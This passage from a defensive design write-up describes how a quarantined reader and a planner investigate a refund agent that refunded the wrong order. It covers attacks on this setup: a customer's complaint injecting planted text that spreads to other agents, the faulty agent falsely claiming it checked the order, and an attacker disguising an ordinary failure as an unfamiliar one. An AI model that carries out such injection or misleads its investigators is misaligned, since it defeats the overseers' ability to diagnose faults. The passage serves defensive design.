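| An engineer who approves each change after a test that includes a repeated refund | Harmful repairs | Careless approval, and damage the test does not cover |
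| A repair agent that receives the approved change without the report, and no shared memory for B to write to | Planted text spreading to other agents | Mistakes in the approved change |

The investigation would start with A's five refund requests, all for the same order. The shop's database shows that this order did not include a lamp and that the shop refunded it months ago. The planner then gives the quarantined reader a list of the customer's purchases and asks which one the complaint is about. The reader answers "lamp". B finds the mistake when the lamp's order number in the database differs from the one A used. The theory about the duplicate check never reaches the planner, because the planner never asks for it.

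The customer still has some influence because the reader's answer depends on the complaint. Someone who falsely complained about a more expensive lamp would get an accurate diagnosis of A's mistake and possibly an undeserved refund. The report would therefore present the choice of item as the customer's claim and the two order numbers as confirmed.

The design also explains less than a free investigation might. It shows that A chose the wrong order, but the reason may be in A's reasoning. The planner could ask the reader a yes-or-no question about whether A ever compared the item with the order. A could still mislead the reader by falsely stating that it had made the comparison, so the report should not treat the reader's answer as confirmed.

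Unfamiliar failures are the hardest case. Every list needs an "other" option so that the reader doesn't have to force a new kind of fault into an old category. When the reader picks "other", someone has to read the prose in the trace. An engineer could do that, or the operator could start a second session in which B reads the whole trace without any tools, and treat everything in B's report as untrusted. An attacker who understood the design would try to make an ordinary failure look unfamiliar, so that the planted explanation reaches a reader that is free to repeat it.
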